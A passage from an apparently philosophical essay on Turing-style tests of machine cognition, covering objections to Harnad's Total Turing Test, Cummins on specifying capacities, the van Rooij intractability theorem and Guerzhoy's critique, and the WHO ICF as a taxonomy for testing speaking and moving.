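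It is hard to find a rule that puts blushing on one side of this line and bleeding on the other. One possible rule, counting whatever people notice without instruments, leaves out brain signals but includes bleeding, which anyone notices when a friend cuts a finger. Three of Harnad's nine man-made friends do not bleed, and the reader has to accept that nobody became suspicious in forty years. Another rule, counting what a person does but not what merely happens in her body, excludes bleeding but also excludes blushing, since people do not blush on purpose.

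A tester who wants to include blushing in the test but exclude bleeding needs a reason connected with the mind. She might say that people blush because they realise what others think of them, whereas a cut finger bleeds whatever its owner is thinking. That is a good reason, but it is a claim about which behaviour bears on cognition, and the reply was supposed to work without such claims.

Harnad's rule is to judge details of the brain by their effect on what the candidate can do. That rule doesn't help here, because engineers have to know whether heart rate belongs to T3 before they can tell whether a candidate has passed.

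The defender could instead count every observable difference. Nobody would then have to judge which differences are relevant, and a pass would be just as convincing. But a robot that did everything humans do except blush would fail, and the failure would reveal very little about its mind.

### French's seagulls and his subcognitive questions

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Robert French (1990) bases his criticism of Turing's test on this excess. He imagines an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there cannot agree on a definition of flight, so they certify a machine as flying only if they can never tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. They admit that the test requires more than flight, but they only want to be certain that anything that passes can fly. Bullets and soap bubbles fail, as they should, but so do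 helicopters, bats and hummingbirds. Perhaps only gulls from that island would pass. French believes that passing Turing's test would similarly guarantee intelligence, but only the intelligence of a human being from a particular culture.

He supports this with what he calls subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on unconscious associations people build up over their lives. His interrogator first puts the questions to a sample of people, and later picks as human whichever candidate comes closer to their average. One task measures how quickly a candidate recognises words, since people identify "butter" faster after "bread" than after "dog". In another, candidates rate invented names. "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a breakfast cereal, while "Flugly" would suit a child's teddy bear but not a glamorous film star. A third kind of question uses only everyday words, such as how good dry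 leaves are as hiding places.

French argues that nobody could ban such questions as unfair, because ordinary questions draw on the same associations. A tester will want to ask for analogies and unusual comparisons, since making them is a sign of intelligence, and the answers depend on how a person's concepts overlap. They also depend on the person's body. French imagines someone exactly like us except that her eyes are on her knees. She would experience bicycles, long trousers and crowded corridors differently, so enough questions would expose her, although the position of her eyes has nothing to do with how intelligent she is.

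French's claim that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could pass now looks weaker. He considered programmers entering associations one by one, but language models learn them from enormous amounts of human writing. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is why questions about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face exposed so few models. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, included word association, which is similar to French's questions, among six tasks. They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems, ran 72,191 tests with human and AI judges, and concluded that the gap between people and machines is narrowing. However, a five-minute chat with an untrained interrogator is much easier to pass than French's test, in which the interrogator already has the averaged answers of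 a sample of people.

French's main point does not depend on that prediction. A machine that learns to rate "Flugly" as people do has acquired a human peculiarity that another intelligent being could lack. French holds that intelligence needs some network of unconscious associations, but not necessarily the human one.

But his claim that nobody can separate the two kinds of question is too strong. A tester who asks for an analogy can accept any good one, including one that no human would think of, so human associations stop being an advantage. But she then has to say what makes an analogy good, so she is no longer testing for indistinguishability and has started to write a specification. French reaches a similar conclusion. He recommends that researchers discuss intelligence in terms of abilities such as categorising, learning new concepts and adapting old ones, though he admits that the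 elements of such a theory were still controversial.

### Everything that people can do?

The philosopher Larry Hauser objected that no human being can do everything that human beings can do. His *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993) replied to an earlier presentation of T3, which he read as a condition that anything must meet to have a mind. On that reading, T3 excludes every other animal and threatens to exclude people who are blind, deaf or paralysed. Harnad had said that researchers should capture the normal case first and model the exceptions later, but Hauser doubts that there is a normal case. Many blind people hear better than most sighted people, and all of us have a poor sense of smell compared with dogs.

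Hauser also disputes Harnad's claim that T3 is only a more rigorous version of how people judge one another every day. He says people ordinarily use partial tests. They decide that a dog wants to go out because it behaves in the relevant way, without first checking whether it can exchange letters or ride a bicycle. This is a serious problem for the reply, because if people ordinarily recognize minds one ability at a time, a judge who relies on that practice is already dividing the mind into abilities.

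Hauser's third objection is a dilemma based on Harnad's suspicion that language draws on bodily ability. If the suspicion is right, Hauser argues, passing T2 would be enough to show that a candidate has the bodily capacities too, so T3 would be redundant. If it is wrong, a machine could have language without a body like ours, and failing T3 would be no evidence that it lacked language.

Harnad answers the first half well. Even if language depends on the body, T2 does not test the body directly, and judges can detect a robot's shortcomings more easily than a pen-pal's because they have more evidence. The sampling problem strengthens his answer, since a machine could pass a limited exchange of letters without having the full capacity. On the second half, he says Searle's argument shows that a pure program that passed T2 would have no mind. That may justify asking for more than T2 as a test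 of mind, but Hauser's point about language still holds. A robot that talked faultlessly but could not climb stairs would fail T3, and that failure would have no bearing on its command of language.

Paul Schweizer, a philosopher at Edinburgh, thinks T3 is too weak a test. Schweizer (2012), in *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test*, starts from the view that what people's words and thoughts are about depends partly on the community whose language they share. A T3 robot joins a community that humans created, so it might use English perfectly even if machines of its kind could never have invented a language. He makes the same complaint about chess programs, which beat people at a game that people invented. He proposes testing a whole population of such machines to see whether they develop a language and culture comparable to ours, starting from the simple surroundings in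 which our ancestors began. This took people tens of thousands of years, so he suggests that simulations might speed it up.

Most individual people would fail such a test too, since they learned their language from others. Schweizer credits them with the ability because other humans have shown it, but that is evidence about their ancestry, not their own conduct. His proposal does show that "everything that people can do" is ambiguous, since it may mean what one person can do or what humanity has done together. The proposal also no longer tests for indistinguishability, because the machines' culture would not have to resemble any human one. The judges would instead need some account of what makes a culture comparable to ours.

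### Hayes and Ford on the test as a goal

Hayes and Ford think that AI researchers should give up the test as a goal. To win, a machine has to hide whatever it does better than people and constantly manage the impression it makes. The program that won one Loebner competition, an annual Turing test, sometimes made deliberate typos and corrected them at human speed. Harnad has no interest in such tricks, but his standard requires the same concealment, because a robot that multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly could be told apart from a person.

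They also point out that the standard for passing changes over time. ELIZA's conversation struck some people as quite human when it first appeared, but judges at the Loebner competition immediately recognized a program as a machine if it resembled ELIZA even slightly. Some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-informed paragraphs. It is also impossible to say what the test measures without referring to the test itself. If it measures "human conversational competence", the only definition of that competence is the ability to pass.

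Their complaint that the test cannot measure partial progress needs some qualification, since the scores in Jones and Bergen's study range from 21 to 73 per cent. But GPT-4o and ELIZA score about the same, so the scale does not measure progress in the use of language, and the complaint is right in substance.

Hayes and Ford draw a different lesson from aeroplanes than Harnad does. Inventors copied birds for centuries and made little progress. The Wright brothers separated the problems of lift, power-to-weight ratio, lateral stability and control of pitch and yaw, and solved them one at a time. Their aeroplane could not land on a branch and would fail any test of flying like a bird. Harnad could object that he wants to explain how people work, and that a jet does not explain how gulls fly. Hayes and Ford anticipate this objection and reply that artificial flight does partly explain gulls,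 because engineers discovered the airfoil by experimenting with artificial wings and could then recognise one in a gull's wing. Their example is good evidence that a list of sub-problems can be more useful than a demand for perfect imitation. It is less helpful for finding such a list for cognition, because everybody agreed on what counted as staying in the air, and there is no such agreement about what counts as cognition.

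### The choice of judge, time and trials

The reply succeeds as a description of an ideal. Someone can understand what it would mean for a machine to live among people for a lifetime without anyone noticing a difference, and can want to build such a machine, without needing a list of capacities. It is unclear whether the ideal covers things such as blushing, but most ideals have borderline cases.

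A test that somebody can actually run, though, has particular judges, who ask certain questions and stop after a certain time, and these choices determine what is tested, as a list would have done. Replacing online workers with undergraduates was enough to turn two passes into failures. Interrogators who preferred small talk left reasoning almost untested, as a list that omitted reasoning would have done. So the tester must specify the judge, the time and the trials instead of the capacities, and this need is easier to overlook.

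Live judges have one advantage over a list, since they can find a failure that no list-maker foresaw. But to find out which capacities a pass covers, researchers have to go back through the transcripts and sort the questions. Jones and Bergen did this, so they still needed a list, which they had to write after the games, with categories such as small talk, social and emotional questions, situational awareness, and knowledge and reasoning for their interrogators' strategies.

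## What it takes to specify a capacity exactly

Jones and Bergen had the transcripts in front of them when they wrote their categories. A tester who wants to say beforehand what a machine must do has no transcripts to sort and must write a specification from scratch. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), the philosopher of psychology Robert Cummins explains why that can be hard. He argues that the main task of psychology is to explain capacities, such as seeing depth, learning a language, planning, or working out what someone else is thinking.

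He contrasts capacities with effects, which are regularities that experimenters discover. In the McGurk effect, for example, people hear a consonant like the one a speaker's mouth appears to be making. Experimenters didn't have to discover that people can see depth or learn languages, because everyone knows it already. But someone can know that people have a capacity without knowing exactly what that capacity is.

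Cummins treats a capacity as a complicated disposition. Salt is soluble because it would dissolve if put in water, other things being equal. To describe a disposition, one has to know what triggers it and what counts as showing it. That is easy for salt, and fairly easy for multiplication, where two numerals go in and the numeral for their product comes out. Cummins asks how anyone would do the same for understanding Chinese. The input might be a sentence, or the sentence together with the whole conversation before it and the speaker's facial expression. The output might be a reply, an action, or nothing at all, since a person can understand a remark and ignore it.

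On this account, Harnad and Daniel Simon were both partly right in their 1986 Usenet exchange. No experiment is needed to establish that people can name objects or follow descriptions, but someone can know this without knowing what would count as doing these things appropriately.

### The function that a system computes

Cummins equates specifying a capacity with what the vision neuroscientist David Marr called the computational problem. In *Vision* (1982), Marr distinguished what a system computes from the procedure it uses and from the physical parts that carry out the procedure. What it computes is a mathematical function, which pairs each input with an output.

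*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) uses sorting as a simple example to explain the distinction. A sorter takes a list and returns the same items in order. One procedure, bubble sort, keeps swapping neighbours that are the wrong way round until none are left. Another takes the items one at a time and inserts each in its proper place. A computer, a brain, a system of water pipes or a group of people passing cards to each other could run either procedure, and the capacity would still be sorting.

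This view is attractive to a tester because, if she can state the function first, she can test any machine by giving it inputs and checking the outputs, without a theory of how people or machines do the task. The rest of this section is mostly about how far that works for capacities less clearly defined than sorting.

### Three ways to multiply

Cummins uses three imaginary multiplying machines to explain which features of behaviour belong to a capacity. M1 uses the method children learn at school, working through the multiplier digit by digit. M2 uses repeated addition, so it takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12. M3 computes the product, calculates how long M2 would have taken, and delays its answer to match.

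Suppose M1 takes one second for each digit of the multiplier and M2 takes one second for each number it adds.

| Problem | Answer from all three | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 7 | 84 | 2 seconds | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 24 × 7 | 168 | 2 seconds | 24 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 99 × 7 | 693 | 2 seconds | 99 seconds | 99 seconds |
| 100 × 7 | 700 | 3 seconds | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |

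All three can multiply. They are weakly equivalent, meaning they give the same outputs for the same inputs but may use different methods. Weak equivalence also occurs beyond toy examples. Cummins cites a 1992 proof that for any parser (a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences) written in a certain programming language, someone can construct a neural network that produces the same parses.

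M2's slowness with large multipliers is an incidental effect, a feature of behaviour that comes from how a system does a task and isn't part of the capacity itself. M3 shows exactly the same pattern of delays, but there the pattern isn't incidental, because M3 computes and produces the delays as a second task alongside multiplying.

A tester may be unable to tell M2 from M3 by timing their answers, but Cummins suggests three ways to try. The tester could look for a fault that stops the delays without stopping the multiplication. She could use enormous numbers, because working out the right delay might take M3 so long that it answers too late. She could also check whether the delays change with what the machine believes or is trying to do. If they do, they can't be a mere by-product of the way it multiplies.

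Psychologists have had the same argument about people. People take longer to imagine turning an object when the turn is larger. Some researchers think this is an incidental effect of rotating something like a picture in the mind. Others think people time their answers using what they know about roughly how long a real object would take to turn. On the second view, people are behaving like M3, and the timing belongs to a capacity for estimating how long things take. So whether a feature is incidental can be a substantial scientific question, and the behaviour alone may not be enough to answer it.

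### Whether to demand human timing and human errors

If the capacity being tested is multiplication, the test should not require human timing. M1 does everything a multiplier has to do, so failing it for being faster than M2 would make no sense. A builder whose machine was too quick could also add a clock to slow it down, as M3's builder did, and the machine would pass without multiplying any more like a person.

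Errors can also be incidental effects of the method used. The wrong sum that Turing's witness gave is exactly what a person adding in columns gets by forgetting to carry the one from the tens into the hundreds. Someone who added by another method would make other mistakes. A test of addition should mark that sum wrong, and there is no reason to require the mistake.

But timing is sometimes part of the task. A voice system that waits ten seconds before every reply is worse at conversation than one that answers promptly, even if their words are identical. Someone who reaches for a ball too late drops it, whereas the answer to a multiplication problem is still right if it comes late. A reasonable rule for the tester, then, is to include a feature if changing it would make the candidate fail at the task itself. Even where timing counts, this usually means setting a time limit rather than requiring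 the candidate to match a human pattern. A speaker has to reply before the other person gives up waiting, but doesn't have to be slower on questions that people find difficult.

Testers still have a good reason to record timing and errors without scoring them. A fourth machine could look up its answers in a table of every product from 1 × 1 to 999 × 999. It would be weakly equivalent to M1 on any test within that range, but it would have no answer for 1,000 × 7. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that any finite set of observations fits infinitely many functions, so no number of correct answers proves that a machine is computing the function the tester had in mind. But the fourth machine would take the same time over 2 × 2 as over 987 × 654, and a tester who noticed this would have a reason to try larger numbers.

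Incidental effects matter even more to someone who wants to explain how people do a task. Cummins notes that when two theories account equally well for the same capacity, they may differ only in the incidental effects they predict. He also warns against mistaking prediction for explanation. Sailors used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides, and his explanation did not improve the tables. Human timing is therefore useful to Harnad, who wants to reverse-engineer human beings, but not to someone testing arithmetic. I would use "human-level" as most testers do, to describe how well the candidate does the task, and would require human slips and delays only in a test of human likeness.

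### Intelligent chess

Multiplication has one right answer for each problem, but Cummins thinks many psychological capacities are different. His example is chess. A chess player can be described as a function from the position on the board to the next move, but he says a great many different functions of this kind amount to playing intelligent chess. One strong player opens with the king's pawn and another with the queen's pawn, and either may do the opposite next week. Cummins concludes that in practice the only way to specify a chess function is to write a program that computes it.

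In Marr's approach, researchers state the function first and then look for the procedure. If they can state the function only by writing the procedure, they have nothing independent to check the procedure against. Cummins raises this problem for explanations, asking how anyone could compare two explanations of a capacity that nobody can describe independently of them.

A tester who wants to settle on a test before the theory exists has the same problem. Suppose two research groups each write a program as their account of intelligent chess and use its moves as the answer key for their test. Each program gets full marks on its own group's test and fails the other group's test at the first position where the programs choose different moves, but neither result shows which program plays intelligently.

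Machine learning does not make a capacity easier to specify. Cummins grants that a programmer can train a neural network to do a task that she has no idea how to do herself, but he points out that she still needs a training set, which pairs inputs with correct responses. Somebody has to decide what the inputs are and which responses count as correct.

A better answer is to accept a set of responses to each input, rather than one correct output, and fail the candidate only if it gives a response outside the set. Mathematicians call such a pairing of inputs and responses a relation. Cummins describes researchers as specifying a capacity "as a function or relation", so his account allows this.

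A test can accept many responses and still be exact. One example is sorting a pack of 52 cards by number, ignoring the suits. The four cards of each number can come in any order, which gives 24¹³ acceptable results, or nearly 900 quadrillion. That is too many to list, but a person can check a sorted pack in a minute because a short rule defines which results are acceptable.

The rules of chess determine exactly which moves are legal (there are 20 in the opening position), but not which are intelligent. A tester could accept any move that strong players have made in the same position, but a game soon reaches positions that nobody has recorded. She could ask a panel of experts, who can often recognise a sensible move without being able to write a chess program, but the result would then depend on her choice of judges, as it does in Turing's test. Or she could ignore individual moves and count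 wins against players of known strength.

Counting wins is exact, and chess clubs did it long before anyone had a theory of how people play. Cummins's example is therefore less damaging to testers than it first appears, because it rules out only an answer key with one move per position. But counting wins changes what is tested, since a machine may win with moves that no human player would consider. It can measure strength at chess, but not whether a machine plays as people do. Conversation is harder to test this way because ordinary conversation has no score.

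### A formal condition for human-like behaviour

Van Rooij and colleagues use sets of acceptable responses in a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. They wanted to prove something about how hard it is to build a human-like machine by training it on human data, a problem they call AI-by-Learning. The central condition is that a program must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε

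The symbols have the following meanings.

- *s* is a situation, drawn at random from a distribution *D* that pairs situations with what people do in them.
- *A* is the candidate program, and *A*(*s*) is what it does in situation *s*.
- *B* is the set of all the behaviours that are possible at all, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set of behaviours that people may display in situation *s*.
- |*B*ₛ| and |*B*| are the numbers of behaviours in the two sets, so |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the chance of hitting an acceptable behaviour by picking blindly.
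- ε is the margin by which the program has to beat blind picking.
- Pr is the probability, taken over the situations, that the program's behaviour is an acceptable one.

In the full definition, the margin ε depends on *n*, the length of the description of a situation. It may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. The definition also limits the length of the program to *K* and requires the training method to produce a passing program with probability at least δ, which may shrink in the same gradual way. *K* and δ concern the builder's task, so a tester with a finished machine needs only the condition displayed above.

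Suppose the machine is a box with 100 recorded phrases, and that in every situation exactly four of them would be acceptable. If someone asks, "Tea or coffee?", the four might be "Tea, please", "Coffee, please", "Neither, thanks" and "Whatever you're having". A machine that picks phrases at random succeeds 4 per cent of the time. If ε is 0.01, the pass mark is 0.04 + 0.01, or 5 per cent, so a machine passes even if only one in twenty of its answers is acceptable.

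Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set the bar as low as they could, to show that even a feeble imitation of people is hard to learn. A tester would replace the right-hand side with something stricter, such as 0.95. The form of the condition is still useful to her because it includes the four things a test must fix: the situations (*D*), the acceptable responses (*B*ₛ), the people whose behaviour goes into *B*ₛ, and the pass mark (the right-hand side).

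Only *B*ₛ and the distribution of situations make the formula specific to humans, and van Rooij and colleagues do not specify either of them. If *B*ₛ held the calls that a gull might make in situation *s*, the same formula would define gull-like behaviour.

How somebody fills them in can decide the result. Simon's question about all, most or one human being applies here. Suppose a thousand people answer the question about tea or coffee by choosing from the 100 phrases. Four phrases are common, and another 26 are chosen by at least one person, perhaps as a joke. Suppose also that a machine chooses one of the four common phrases 20 per cent of the time and one of the 26 rare ones 8 per cent of the time, and that other situations follow the same pattern. If *B*ₛ contains only the common phrases, the machine scores 20 per cent against a pass mark of 5 and passes. If *B*ₛ contains every phrase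 that anyone chose, it scores 28 per cent against a pass mark of 31 and fails.

The description of a situation, *s*, also needs to include the earlier conversation. If each situation consists of a single remark, a machine could do very well by always replying "Sorry, could you say that again?", which is acceptable after almost anything. Including the history prevents this, because nobody accepts the same request five times in a row. The tester also needs the history to check consistency. "I have two brothers" and "I'm an only child" are both acceptable answers to a question about family, but not from the same person in the same conversation.

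### The intractability theorem

After defining the problem, van Rooij and colleagues prove that it is intractable. They call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. For an input of size 100, a method that needs *n*³ steps finishes after a million, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes more than 10³⁰.

Their proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples, each a string of zeros and ones labelled 0 or 1. She is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and she has to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, given standard assumptions in the field, despite the large difference between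 them.

The argument then runs by contradiction.

1. Suppose a fast training method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. There are two possible behaviours and one is acceptable, so blind picking succeeds half the time.
3. Run the method several times, try each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one.
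4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.
5. This procedure would be fast and would nearly always be right, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So no such training method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues grant the builder perfect data and any training method, present or future, and reason that real engineers must face a harder task. They conclude that any system people build in the near future will be a "decoy" that differs from human beings in a vast number of situations. They apply this conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception as well as to cognition as a whole. They add that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

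### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the mistake to a change in the meaning of *D*. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets *D* be any distribution that a fast procedure can sample from. Step 2 depends on this broader definition because the strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance do not come from human behaviour. The proof therefore does not rule out a training method that works very well on human behaviour but fails on those strings.

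He supports the point with a reduction to absurdity. The proof would be the same if one replaced "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled images, yet neural networks learned to do that years ago. It would also be the same for deciding whether a picture is brighter or darker than a mid-grey, which is trivial to learn. Since the argument would "prove" that these tasks are intractable too, it can't be sound for any particular task.

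The theorem does establish that no fast method can learn every efficiently computable pattern from examples. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known this, at least in outline, since the 1980s. It is a result about the worst case, which may be nothing like the case at hand. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives an older example. In 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete, and so almost certainly intractable in general, to decide whether a neural network with just two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples. This doesn't stop engineers from training far larger networks every day, because their proof doesn't imply that the examples engineers meet in practice are hard.

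Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly avoid strings of random letters. Guerzhoy argues that a training method can use such structure if its inductive biases, or built-in tendencies, suit the data. Convolutional networks learn well from photographs for this reason. On whether human behaviour can be learned, he claims only that nobody has proved it cannot.

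To repair the proof, someone would have to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically, so Guerzhoy first demands a precise definition of "human-like". According to Guerzhoy, the paper and a social media post by van Rooij both argue that *D* is not completely arbitrary, because a fast procedure must be able to sample from it. He replies that this restriction still allows countless distributions that no human would ever produce.

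Another possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out very complicated procedures with pen and paper. Some of these procedures scramble their input so thoroughly that no one could learn the pattern from examples, so perhaps human behaviour does contain unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts that this would be interesting. Learning may become much easier if the data include the written working. Without it, the task becomes artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. People can't do that either, so a machine's failure at it would not show that the machine lacks a human ability.

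Both sides restated their positions in 2026. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest present the theorem as showing that training cannot realistically produce human-level cognition, and they do not answer the objection in their main text. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy argues that the proof concerns a claim other than the headline one. By then, the journal that published the theorem had accepted his critique.

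He also makes a new argument, that if physical processes produced human beings, and producing them is intractable, then either a standard assumption of computer science is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks making minds is intractable in general. It is a weaker objection to the theorem itself, because evolution did not learn from a sample of human behaviour.

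Guerzhoy is right about the proof. His objection also applies to van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing machines fail even the low standard in the definition. Whether they do depends on *B*ₛ. If *B*ₛ contains every sensible reply to a typed message, a random string of letters is almost never in it, so with ε at 0.01 a machine passes by making sense about once in a hundred messages. GPT-4.5 could hardly have persuaded interrogators that it was human in 73 per cent of Jones and Bergen's games if it had made sense that rarely. This doesn't refute the theorem, which is about methods that must cope with every distribution and with ever longer situations. But the claim about existing machines needs a much narrower *B*ₛ than most readers would expect, and van Rooij and colleagues do not supply one.

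Guerzhoy concedes that "human-level language generation" is hard to define formally. One candidate he mentions is an extended Turing test, in which nobody, including experts, can tell the system's language from a person's in any context. That definition would suit Harnad, but it would not help repair the proof, because a mathematical derivation cannot depend on human judgments.

### Formalising a capacity before testing it

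Van Rooij's work with Giosuè Baggio offers testers more practical advice than the theorem does. In *Theory before the test* (2021), they argue that psychologists have concentrated on effects and risk losing sight of the capacities they set out to explain. They recommend going back to Marr and stating a capacity formally, as a mapping from inputs to outputs, before collecting data. Theorists can then repeatedly check the statement for plausibility and revise it, a process van Rooij and Baggio call a theoretical cycle.

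One check is whether any system with realistic resources could compute the proposed function. Van Rooij and colleagues say that theories of cognition regularly fail this check. The theorist then looks for the smallest change that makes the function computable in a reasonable time while keeping the idea behind it.

A first attempt to specify the capacity for conversation might say that a good speaker always chooses the reply that will lead to the best possible conversation over the next ten turns. With a thousand possible replies at each turn, there are 10³⁰ possible continuations. Unless there is some shortcut, nobody could compare them all, so people cannot be choosing replies this way, and a test built on this specification would fail everyone. A second attempt might accept any reply that deals with the last remark and doesn't contradict anything the speaker has said before, which people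 can manage most of the time. The theorist has improved the specification without running an experiment, and *B*ₛ has grown from one ideal reply to a large set of adequate ones.

Some psychologists think this is the wrong order. Rubin, who defends early theorising, quotes Nak and colleagues (2026) as saying that it seems futile to explain something before knowing whether it occurs. He answers that even a tentative theory can help researchers decide where to look. Cummins's distinction gives a simpler answer for capacities, because nobody doubts that people hold conversations, whereas researchers may well doubt whether a newly reported effect is real.

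A more serious limitation is that a formal statement can be exact and still wrong. Oude Maatman argues in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it* that the main problem with psychological theories is that the data fit too many of them, and that writing them in mathematics does not change this. Van Rooij and colleagues largely agree, saying that any formal account of a capacity remains a conjecture and that the checks reduce the number of possible accounts, but never to one.

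Two testers could write equally precise specifications of conversation that differ on whether a murmured "mm-hm" counts as taking a turn. A system that murmurs while its partner is talking would be interrupting under one specification and listening politely under the other. Both specifications are computable and easy to apply. To choose between them, the testers need to know what people are doing when they say "mm-hm", and, as Cummins warns, everyday categories such as "taking a turn" may not match the ones that matter.

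## What a finer division of speaking and moving would have to contain

Testers can start dividing speaking into smaller parts without first settling what "mm-hm" means. Doctors and psychologists divided up human abilities long before anyone wanted to apply the results to a machine. They produced several taxonomies, which are ordered lists of capacities and the narrower abilities within each one.

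A finer list isn't necessarily better. "Moving the left arm" is finer than "moving", but a tester still wouldn't know what the arm should do, how well or how often.

### Six conditions for a usable taxonomy

The psychologist Patrick Kyllonen argues in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics* that a list of human abilities should be comprehensive but short, with little overlap between entries and clear demands in each. A list for testing machines needs more, because a machine may have one ability without the others that usually come with it in people. It should meet six conditions.

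1. Every entry names tasks. Otherwise two testers can agree on a heading and test different things. "Reads a shopping list aloud" is testable, but "has good verbal skills" is not.
2. Every entry gives the range of situations. Success in one place is weak evidence about another. "Walks on dry floors, gravel and wet leaves" is better than "walks".
3. Difficulty has anchored levels, with an example task to mark each one. Without anchors, one tester's "moderate" is another's "severe". Carrying an empty cup could mark a low level, and carrying a full one upstairs a higher level.
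4. A tester can score each entry separately. Otherwise a strength can hide a weakness. Clear pronunciation should earn no marks for taking turns.
5. No entry presupposes human anatomy without cause. A machine may get the same result by other means. "Opens a door with a round handle" is better than "turns the wrist", unless the wrist is the point, as it would be in a robot built to demonstrate tennis strokes.
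6. Together, the entries cover the capacity. A machine can fail at whatever the list omits, and no score will reveal it. If a list for speaking included only reading aloud, System A would pass it without being able to hold a conversation.

The range of situations affects the score directly. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) describes a task as a set of problems and shows that a tester can summarise a system's results by their average, worst case or best case. Suppose a robot completes every walk on dry floors, 90 per cent of walks on gravel and 20 per cent on wet leaves. Its best case is 100 per cent and its worst is 20 per cent. Its average is 70 per cent if the three surfaces are equally common, and much lower if most walks are on wet leaves.

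He also distinguishes testing a system on the tasks it was built for from testing its abilities. In an ability test, the tasks are samples used to estimate how the system would do on others like them. The tasks an entry names therefore have to represent the rest, which is another reason to give the range.

An entry that meets the first five conditions might look like this:

- Ability: closing a garment by joining its fasteners, by any means.
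- Situations: coats, shirts and cardigans in adult sizes, in ordinary indoor light.
- Level 1: a coat with three large buttons, lying on a table.
- Level 2: a shirt with seven small buttons, on a stand.
- Level 3: the same shirt on a person who is talking and shifting about.
- Score: the share of garments closed correctly within two minutes, separately for each level.

This entry does not mention fingers, and a tester could use it now. The sixth condition applies to the whole list, and covering "moving" would take a great many entries like this one.

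### The WHO's classification of functioning

WHO's *International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health* (ICF, 2001) comes closest to covering both speaking and moving. It has up to 1,424 codes, which health workers and statisticians use to record what people can do and what makes it harder. WHO updates it every year.

WHO gives speaking the code d330 and defines it as producing "words, phrases and longer passages in spoken messages", with literal and implied meaning. Its examples are expressing a fact and telling a story. Conversation has a separate code, d350, with subdivisions for starting, sustaining and ending an exchange, and sustaining one includes taking turns. Signing and writing also have their own codes, so a fluent signer who never uses her voice gets full credit for her language without it being classed as speaking.

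System A fits the codes well. It could pass at speaking, since it reads stories aloud, and would fail at sustaining a conversation. System B, which converses but pronounces words badly, is harder to place. The definition of speaking doesn't mention clarity, and WHO puts voice and speech functions in a separate part of the ICF, with the body's physiological functions. The standard there is the statistical norm for humans, which is of little use for assessing speech from a loudspeaker.

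The ICF is more detailed about moving, and a tester who works through its codes will at least not overlook activities such as climbing stairs. Walking (d450) is moving on foot "so that one foot is always on the ground". WHO divides it into walking less than a kilometre, walking more than a kilometre, walking on different surfaces such as grass, ice or a ship's deck, and walking around obstacles. Moving around (d455) covers other ways of moving, including crawling, climbing, running, jumping and swimming. Picking up coins comes under fine hand use (d440).

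But because the wording specifies feet, the wheeled robot in the household contest would have complete difficulty with walking, however smoothly it crossed a room. If the tester only wants to know whether the robot can reach the kitchen, it shouldn't fail for lacking feet. It should still fail on stairs, because it can't climb them to get to the bedroom.

A coder rates the difficulty of each activity from 0 to 4.

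| Rating | Difficulty | Percentage band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0–4 |
| 1 | Mild | 5–24 |
| 2 | Moderate | 25–49 |
| 3 | Severe | 50–95 |
| 4 | Complete | 96–100 |

A rater can score capacity and performance separately. WHO defines capacity as the highest level a person is likely to reach in a standard setting, and performance as what the person does in their current surroundings, with whatever help they have there. WHO gives the example of a person without vocal cords who speaks using a device. This person has moderate difficulty in daily life (2), severe difficulty in the standard setting without the device (3) and mild difficulty there with it (1), which gives the full code d330.231. Since the device works better in the standard setting than in daily life, something in the person's life, such as stress or other people's attitudes, may be making speech harder.

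A talking machine at a hotel reception desk might fail to get 6 of 50 messages across in a quiet test room, which is 12 per cent, or mild difficulty. At the desk, with a lift bell ringing and a baby crying, it might fail with 20 of 50, which is 40 per cent, or moderate difficulty. If its loudspeaker counts as part of the machine, the code is d330.21. If the loudspeaker counts as a device, the machine cannot speak at all without it, and the code becomes d330.241. WHO treats capacity without assistance as a person's true ability, so two testers who classed the loudspeaker differently would report mild difficulty and complete difficulty for the same machine. The question seldom arises with people, because everyone can tell the person from the device.

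Counting failed messages is also only one way to use the percentages. WHO intended researchers to calibrate them against population standards and to develop the assessment procedures later. More than twenty years later, University of Sydney's *The ICF* (2023) still describes the scale as needing calibration against existing measuring tools. The bands are also very uneven. If failures are counted, a machine that fails with half its messages and one that fails with 19 out of 20 both have severe difficulty.

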